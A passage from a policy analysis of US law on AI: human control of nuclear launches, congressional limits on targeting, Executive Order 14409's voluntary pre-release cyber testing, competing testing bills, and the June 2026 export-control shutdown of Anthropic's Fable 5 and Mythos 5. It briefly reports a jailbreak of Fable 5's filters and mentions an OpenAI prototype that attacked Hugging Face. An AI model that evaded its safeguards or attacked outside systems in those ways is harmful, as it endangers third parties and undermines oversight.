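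### A statute requiring human control of nuclear launches

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states Congress's policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decisions to use nuclear weapons. The section is not a ban and contains no penalty or limit on spending. A President who automated part of the launch process might not be violating it, but a court could still treat it as evidence of Congress's will and find the President's power at its lowest ebb.

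A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues would have gone further by barring the use of federal money to let an autonomous system launch a nuclear weapon, or choose its targets, without meaningful human control. The ban would have applied even if an enemy had struck first. If Congress enacted such a law and a President defied it, the President would have to show that the Constitution gives Congress no power over the matter.

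Deeks and Waxman (2023), in *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, describe two arguments a President might make against such a ban. The first is that the choice of weapon is a matter of tactics. Robert Turner, a legal scholar whom Mulligan quotes, argued that Congress can no more forbid the use of a weapon already in the arsenal, at least in defense, than it can order a unit from one hill to another. The second is that the President controls the chain of command. In 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, wrote that the President alone chooses who performs command functions in the field. Deeks and Waxman suggest that the same reasoning might let a President choose a machine.

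Supporters of the bill could reply that Congress did not have to provide nuclear weapons, so it may attach general conditions to their use. They could also cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the weapons in the custody of a civilian commission and let the military have them only when the President directed a transfer. A human-control rule also arguably protects the President's command, because it stops a machine from making the decision.

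That last argument makes the Markey bill easier to defend than many other nuclear limits, because the bill would have left the decision to launch with the President. A 2017 bill, by contrast, would have barred a President from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. It would have applied even after a conventional attack on the United States, when a President's claim to act in defense is strongest.

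Deeks and Waxman think that claims of exclusive presidential power over tactics are often overstated, though they do not predict who would win a dispute. They suggest a safer draft that would forbid spending on developing an autonomous launch system, since deciding what weapons the country has is plainly Congress's job. A harder case would arise if the system already existed and a President believed that only an automatic response could save the country. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (Rudesill 2021) argues that nuclear weapons have no special constitutional status and that Congress should give them special status by statute.

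A valid law might still be hard to enforce in a crisis. The President has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and the launch system prioritizes speed and confirming that the order is genuine. In *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, an essay in Executive Functions, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith doubts that government lawyers or subordinates would stop an unreasonable order. A ban on building an autonomous system would apply long before a crisis, which is another reason to prefer it.

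### A statute on how commanders choose targets

Whether Congress can constitutionally restrict how the President conducts a war depends on how specific the statute is. Congress already forbids some conduct in war through the War Crimes Act and the military code, and few people think those laws are unconstitutional on their face. But if Congress passed a law ordering a general to strike one building and spare another during a battle, it would be taking over the work of command.

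Many AI proposals fall between the two. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends a law that would give a human operator at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defensive systems that must react faster.

Mansour (2026), in *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations*, sorts such laws by military doctrine's distinction between strategy, which sets the goals of a war; operations, which determine when and where to fight; and tactics, the conduct of a particular battle. Mansour argues that Congress can enact standing rules of engagement, the directives on when forces may fight, and that it has the strongest case for regulating strategy and operations. The five-second rule would govern a tactical matter, the moment of firing, but it would apply to every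 battle and leave the choice of target to the commander. The waiver also strengthens the constitutional case for the rule, since an officer could set the rule aside when a delay would cost lives.

If a President ordered the armed forces to ignore that rule without using the waiver, presidential power would again be at its lowest ebb. The order could stand only if it were among the command decisions that Congress cannot restrict by statute. Scholars in the field disagree most about which decisions those are.

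A 2002 Justice Department memo on interrogation made the broadest claim for the President, asserting that Congress could not set the terms on which a President controls operations during a war. The department later withdrew the memo, but Mansour warns that a future administration could revive its argument in a war against China or to meet the demands of AI weapons. In 1916, William Howard Taft, a former President and later Chief Justice, made the narrower claim that Congress could not order the army to fight battles on a certain plan. Many modern scholars agree that day-to-day combat decisions belong to the President.

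Barron and Lederman (2008), in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, urged scholars to focus less on what Presidents may do when Congress is silent and more on whether they may defy a statute. They trace broad claims of a right to defy statutes mostly to the period since the Korean War. They do accept that Congress cannot displace the President as head of the armed forces, so it could not, for instance, put a general beyond the President's supervision. Prakash goes further and finds no exclusive presidential power even over the conduct of war, noting that early Presidents signed detailed military laws and tried to carry them out.

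The historical evidence favors Congress on general rules such as the five-second pause. The President's case gets stronger as a law comes closer to dictating a particular attack. The Supreme Court has made statements supporting this, including a line in *Hamdan* that Congress cannot "direct the conduct of campaigns," but it did not need them to decide the cases. Presidents often sign a defense bill and announce that they will apply a disputed section only as far as their command powers allow. A court might never settle such a dispute, because few people would have the legal right to sue. Congress would then have to rely on its control of money, for example by refusing to buy weapons that cannot pause for an operator.

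### An order stopping a private company's model

Suppose a President tells an American developer to withdraw a model from all its customers because criminals might use it, and cites no statute. This case most resembles the steel seizure because the President is acting at home, against a private business, without Congress's approval.

The government would say that Congress has been silent, because no federal law deals with the release of AI models as such. The company would reply that Congress has passed limited laws on defense production, exports and foreign emergencies, none of which includes a general power to halt a domestic product. That argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 1952, when Congress had dealt with seizures directly. But the company could win even if a court found silence, because the President would still need some power that comes with the office. The best candidate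 is the duty to repel attacks. That duty might justify a brief emergency order if a model were disabling hospitals or power stations, but it would be a poor basis for keeping a product off the market because of what someone might do with it.

Presidents usually avoid this weak position by citing a statute. The administration did so in June 2026 when it applied export controls to Anthropic, a use that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. Courts must then decide what the statute means, applying *Loper Bright* and possibly the major questions doctrine. IEEPA would be an awkward choice for halting a purely domestic release, because the threat must come largely from abroad and the property must involve a foreign interest. However, its powers to block and prohibit transactions fit a halt better than they fitted a tariff.

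The President can also avoid the problem by asking developers to cooperate instead of requiring them to. Executive Order 14409 needed no new power over developers because its testing arrangement is voluntary. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. A company that depends on government contracts may feel unable to refuse, and if it never sues, no judge will examine the source of the President's authority.

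The government's two attempts to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, show how much a specific statute can matter. President Trump tried in 2020 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the act protects the exchange of information. In 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and required its owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

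A law allowing the government to stop an AI model would put the President in the same strong position, but the company could still invoke its constitutional rights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms used to build models but not their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They expect that an approval system with proper procedures would survive a constitutional challenge. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal rules on models whose weights anyone can download.

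Even a specific and valid law depends on the President to carry it out. Trump returned to office the day after the TikTok ban took effect, told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction several times while he looked for a buyer.

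## Who should test frontier models before release

Pre-release testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities before its developer gives it to outside users. Testers might ask the model to break into a practice network, or to guide someone with little training through laboratory work that could produce a pathogen. Developers frequently give testers models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to a May 2026 release from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. Testers often need these versions because they learn little from a model that refuses every dangerous request, and someone may later find a way around the refusals.

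Arguments about who should test frontier models often conflate three jobs. The first is setting the threshold, which means deciding which models need a test and what result counts as dangerous. The second is running the tests, which is technical work. The third is acting on the results, for instance by delaying a release, which requires legal power over a company. One agency could do all three, but being good at one job doesn't prove it is fit for another. For example, knowing how to hack a power station doesn't give someone a special claim to decide how much hacking ability the public should be able to buy.

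### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, creates a testing system that is voluntary and covers only cyber abilities. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to design it: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of CISA. The process that the White House laid out has four steps:

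1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's cyber abilities, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer can bring in a model that it is still building and ask whether it qualifies. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department.
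3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." The government's access comes with conditions that protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which can then use the model to strengthen their defenses.

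Commerce has only an advisory role. The three designers must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. But the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce about a particular model. The order names neither CAISI nor the Energy Department, though the designers may bring in other agencies.

The order is much more specific about the threshold than about the tests. It sets no pass mark and does not specify who will examine a covered model during the 30 days, what they should look for, or whether they must give the developer a report. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear which organizations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, and with what resources. Designation may be the main test, with the 30 days mostly giving agencies time to prepare. Semafor's *The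 White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a column defending the policy, takes roughly that view. It argues that the real use of the process is to give the government a head start on what is coming, since nobody can yet certify a model as safe.

The 30-day window was a compromise. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). In *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the news site Axios cites a source who said that some people involved wanted mandatory testing, but that David Sacks secured the shorter window, the voluntary design and a scope limited to advanced models.

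The Congressional Research Service warned that these concessions could let dangerous models through if a major developer declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the window proved too short to find the risks. It also warned that testing makes agencies a target for the hackers they are trying to stop, because the agencies collect sensitive details about many companies' models.

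### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

A month before the order, Commerce appeared to be the lead agency for testing. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI described itself as the industry's primary government contact for testing commercial AI, a role it held under the direction of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

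Later that month, the Washington Post reported that the White House was considering a proposal to put an AI evaluation center inside the intelligence community, and that Commerce officials were resisting it. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) relays the Post's report and adds that the NSA was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos.

Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to make sure that the NSA had "the most capable hacking tools." He also wanted a role for Commerce, because he thought officials across the government should be looking at what the models can do.

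Himes's remark is an argument for access. It does not settle who should judge the models, because the NSA could receive every new model early while someone else sets the threshold.

The June order leaned toward the intelligence agencies. It gave the NSA director the decision on each model and included Treasury, which had led the response to Mythos, among the designers. It does not cancel CAISI's agreements, so a developer may deal with both a civilian-run federal testing arrangement that covers several kinds of risk and a classified one limited to hacking.

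### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3, two days after the order's deadline, that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document or say what measures testers would use or when companies would start taking part (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026).

Public information about the framework comes mostly from officials and unnamed sources. The White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico's sources, cited by Semafor, expected the vetting to focus on the top American models and exempt cheaper AI software. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, after their release. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies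 wanting to stay in the government's "good graces," which gives Chinese developers little reason to cooperate.

The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticized the framework, as Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

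In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had been able to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because Microsoft, when it signed its agreement with CAISI in May, also announced a similar one with Britain's AI Security Institute (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). If American rules barred a covered model from leaving the country before release, British testers could not examine it until it was released.

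Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worried the government most. These reasons don't apply to the rule that determines which developers must submit models for testing. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the hacking tests classified but publish screening criteria, based on computing power or ability and updated over time, so that developers know whether a review applies to them.

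Some critics suspect that the threshold the government is keeping secret is not a good one. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* quotes the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who bet that officials had classified the process because they would fail to agree on anything better than a count of the computing operations used in training. Such a count is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Ball made the bet before the framework existed, and nobody outside the government can yet tell whether he was right.

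Observers also dispute how voluntary the arrangement is. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary in name only. According to Mondaq's legal analysis, the risk of security scrutiny and reputational damage may make it difficult for companies to refuse.

### The case for each tester

The NSA has the strongest claim to test models' hacking ability. Its staff break into foreign systems and defend American ones, so unlike most civilian testers, they can compare a model's methods with those of real attackers, including methods the government does not discuss in public.

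The same work gives the NSA an interest in the outcome. If a model under test finds a flaw in widely used software, the agency could tell the maker, who would fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign targets. The agency might also value a few weeks of exclusive access to a powerful model more than giving hospitals an early warning. Semafor's columnist counts that offensive value in the policy's favor. For anyone who wants testing mainly to protect the public, it is a conflict of interest, and classification would make it hard for outsiders to learn how the agency had resolved it.

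Another objection is that, under the order, the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides alone, after consultation, whether each model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and the agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. There are currently no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so NIST would publish some after consulting the NSA and CISA.

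That would be a real improvement, but it deals with only one of the two conflicts. The centers would be independent of the companies but not of the Defense Department, which already has contracts with them and would choose them as assessors. A defense contractor could catch a technical error in the NSA's work but would be less likely to challenge the agency's priorities.

CAISI's main advantage is experience. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Its agreements allow testing in classified settings, and it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from across the government. Commerce can therefore take part in classified work, although the dispute in May might suggest otherwise. A company can bring its model to CAISI, and specialists from other agencies can run the tests they know best.

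As a civilian unit in a standards agency, CAISI could publish much more than the NSA. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include all frontier developers.

CAISI is also fragile because no statute establishes it. It began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and Lutnick renamed it and changed its emphasis in June 2025. A later secretary could reorganize it again or let it shrink. This instability matters more for a tester than for many other offices, because developers are unlikely to share their most sensitive work with a unit that may not exist in two years.

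The Energy Department would be hard to replace in testing models for nuclear weapons risks, since few other bodies are allowed to see the restricted data that a serious test requires. But nuclear weapons are a small part of how a frontier model might be misused. To lead all testing, the department would need many more people who understand commercial software and AI agents, and would have to build the relationships with developers that CAISI already has.

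Private auditors could hire faster than a federal agency because they can pay market salaries and developers would pay for the testing. But Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk. An auditor without clearances can see whether a model writes working attack code, but not whether the attack matches one that a foreign intelligence service is planning.

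The other difficulty is that auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. The White House accord also relies on external auditors, but Infosecurity Magazine's account of it doesn't mention licensing them or having an official review their methods, so the companies would in effect choose their own examiners.

These candidates compete less than the argument in Washington suggests. The NSA knows the most about hacking and the Energy Department about nuclear weapons, CAISI has the working relationships, and auditors could take on routine checks. Biden's 2024 memorandum divided testing among the three agencies in roughly this way. Choosing who sets the threshold is harder. Setting it means judging how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product, which technical skill can't settle. The case for having the NSA set the threshold is therefore much weaker than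 the case for having it run hacking tests.

### What the bills would change

Members of Congress have proposed at least four different testers. None of the proposals has become law.

| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a test | Compulsory? | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA, under rules that Commerce writes | First release of a covered model, or release after a substantial change | Yes | Introduced November 10, 2026; before two House committees |
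| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Private verifiers with a Commerce license | The developer's size and use of very large models | Yes, but on a schedule, not at each release | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, provisions on CAISI | CAISI | Evaluation by CAISI, with voluntary standards | No | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| H.R. 9363, substitute text | A renamed CAISI | A voluntary agreement with the developer | No | Draft dated June 22, 2026 |
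| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Deployment of an "advanced" AI system | Yes | Introduced September 2025 |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | In negotiation around August 1, 2026 |

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer wrote with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is closest to the executive order but would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. It would cover serious cyber threats and any help the model could give with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

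Gottheimer would have Commerce write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, which would partly separate setting the threshold from running the tests. That answers some of the Federation of American Scientists' criticism and would give Commerce more authority than it has now. The plan is weakest on biology. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would receive the model and make the recommendations on all these dangers, but it would have to borrow scientists from elsewhere in the government. The usefulness of a 30-day review would depend on how quickly they arrived.

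The FRONTIER Act regulates companies more than individual releases. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires developers of such models to hire an outside verifier if they have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

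A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show independence from the AI industry and propose their own tests and methods, which the under secretary could reject as inadequate. A verifier would then examine how the developer monitors and reduces catastrophic risk, defined mainly as the chance that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favorable conclusion no longer held. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

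Under this schedule, a new model could reach the market between two reports. The developer would have to publish its own assessment of the model's catastrophic risks by the day of release, but no verifier would have to check that assessment first. The verifier's work would, however, cover models that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

Several details of the bill favor developers and verifiers. A company passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with more risk than a mediocre one. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let companies build dangerous models with less computing power. Verifiers could not be sued over a catastrophe unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity may be necessary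 to attract firms, but it also removes one reason to be careful. The system would also start slowly, because the under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and companies would have up to a year after the first suitable license to hire a verifier.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a much larger package, the Great American AI Act, whose contents were later divided among separate bills. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that the package already included the idea of private verifiers, as well as a section on CAISI. The draft would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It also proposed a program in which the Energy Department,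 NIST and the National Science Foundation would provide facilities for evaluating AI systems.

A more modest rival proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" with $20 million a year and legal authority that expires after five years. The center could pay up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal salary rules. It could test for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in classified settings if necessary, but only if the developer agreed. It could not issue or enforce rules.

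The substitute also bars any government, federal or local, from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the center. This protection would make companies more candid. But if a company's files revealed a serious danger, officials would need another basis for acting on it.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, welcomed Trump's order but told Roll Call, "I would go farther" (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). His bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would require developers to join an Energy Department evaluation program and disclose details of a system's training and design. The U.S. Senate text bars anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying and sets a fine of at least $1 million per day of violation. Energy would have 90 days to establish the program, which is very little time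 for a department that would be judging products that the companies' own engineers understand far better.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk over the summer. Buchanan, a law firm that tracks the legislation, reported that the bill might join a package in the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had put off a vote on AI bills in late July for lack of agreement. Thune said only that he wanted to find bills with a large effect and a good chance of bipartisan support. Another Senate proposal, Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would require frontier models to be tested before they reach the wider public.

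The bills will all expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Thune will no longer be majority leader then. The FRONTIER Act had no promise of a House vote even in the summer. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, doubted at the time that the committee would get to it before the election.

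### One model under the order and under the bill

Suppose an American company is finishing a new model in March 2027. The model is very good at breaking into computers and can give useful advice on growing dangerous viruses. The company wants to let a few banks and power companies use it from May 1 and sell it to everyone from June 1.

Under Executive Order 14409, a company planning a June 1 release can ask in March whether its model is covered. The government runs its classified benchmark, the NSA director consults the required officials and designates the model, and the company gives the government access on April 1. Over the next 30 days, agencies can study the model's hacking abilities and start looking for the software flaws it might expose. They also help choose the partners, such as banks and power companies, that get the model on May 1. Everyone else gets it on June 1, and the order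 does not require a finding at any stage that the model is safe.

The advice on viruses does not affect the designation, though CAISI's testers may examine it separately if the company has an agreement with CAISI. If the model had scored just below the secret threshold for hacking, the company would have had no reason under the order to give the government early access. The company could also have skipped the whole process in March without breaking the order, though it might have worried about the government's reaction.

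Now suppose that Congress has passed the American AI Security Act and the Commerce Department's rules cover this model. The company must give the NSA access to the model and hand over its training and safety records before the first release. If it does so on April 1, the initial review can run until May 1 and an extension until May 31. If the rules count the banks' early access as a release, the company may have to postpone that access by a month.

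The review now includes the advice on viruses. Suppose that on May 31 the NSA recommends a stronger filter on biology questions. The company needs two weeks to build and check it, so the public launch moves from June 1 to mid-June. In September the company adds a feature that lets the model work for days without supervision. If that counts as a substantial modification, a new review begins before customers can use the feature.

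The bill would let the company release its model if the government failed to complete the review in time. This protects developers from an agency that stalls, but if the NSA were short of staff in April, the company could release the model in June before the government had examined the biology questions.

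## Who may restrict or stop the release of a model

An agency that finds a dangerous ability in a model may have no power to keep it off the market. Officials have four main ways to influence a release. In a voluntary review, a developer lets them examine a model but stays free to sell it. A license is permission that the law requires before release. An export control also requires a license, but only for transfers abroad or to foreign nationals. An emergency shutdown is an order to stop a model already in use.

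| Method | Legal authority needed | Does that authority exist? | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | The developer's agreement | Yes, under Executive Order 14409 and CAISI's agreements | The release goes ahead |
| License | A statute that bans release without approval | No | The model stays off the market |
| Export control | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes for many goods and technologies, but disputed for access to a model over the internet | Foreign sales stop only if a control already applies |
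| Emergency shutdown | A statute or, in a rare case, the President's own constitutional power | No statute written for AI models | The model stays in use |

An agency with licensing power can delay a product just by working slowly, while an agency that can only order a shutdown has to act first and defend its decision afterward. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control against Anthropic, which resulted in a worldwide shutdown.

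### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that block many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the problem with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Senior officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because the jailbreak was narrow and did not give general access to the model's abilities.

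At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*.

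Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, Americans included.

The letter cited two legal provisions but did not describe the danger in detail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller version of the government's case, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed White House official quoted by Politico said that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as a last resort.

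Anthropic answered the same day with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all eight could produce the one actual exploit demonstrated in the Amazon report. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that other models could do the same things.

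The public evidence supports Anthropic on the narrow technical point, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The government has not published a test that contradicts that evidence. But officials had some reason to worry about the filters, because the filters were the main thing separating a public product from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of hacking abilities.

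### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated Fable 5, who would decide when it could return, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

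Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied acting because of a phone call and said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When asked whether the bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

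Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers said the suit was about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The dismissal left the legal question open, and Commerce could use the same theory again.

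### The terms on which access returned

White House officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could meet that condition, and the administration accepted a weaker one.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

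The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke those commitments or if circumstances changed. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

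Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

Other developers learned little about what they would have to do in the same position. None of these decisions appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The episode also worried foreign customers. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could cut off access overnight.

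### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, its next family of models. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released the models to only about 20 companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had requested the limited release, according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI had been showing the models to officials for a month and knew that it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

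OpenAI accepted the limits but objected to them as a lasting arrangement. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer networks, among others. OpenAI assessed the strongest of the new models as better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

No export control applied to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted. In law, the company could have refused.

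### Why export law fits a hosted model badly

Commerce's licensing power comes from the Export Control Reform Act, and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the Bureau of Industry and Security lists a type of item and the countries to which exporting it requires a license. A company then applies, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments help review the application.

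The bureau can also impose a license requirement without adding anything to the list, by privately telling one company in an "is informed" letter that certain transactions now need a license. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The government had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, a section of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, allows an "is informed" letter when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

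Lawyers disagree most about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The customer sends requests and receives answers, but the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau held that remote use of software is not an export if the software itself is not transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law did not adequately cover it. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill had still passed only the House in late November.

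Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule could cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights, but it is much harder to apply to an ordinary customer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself amount to a release.

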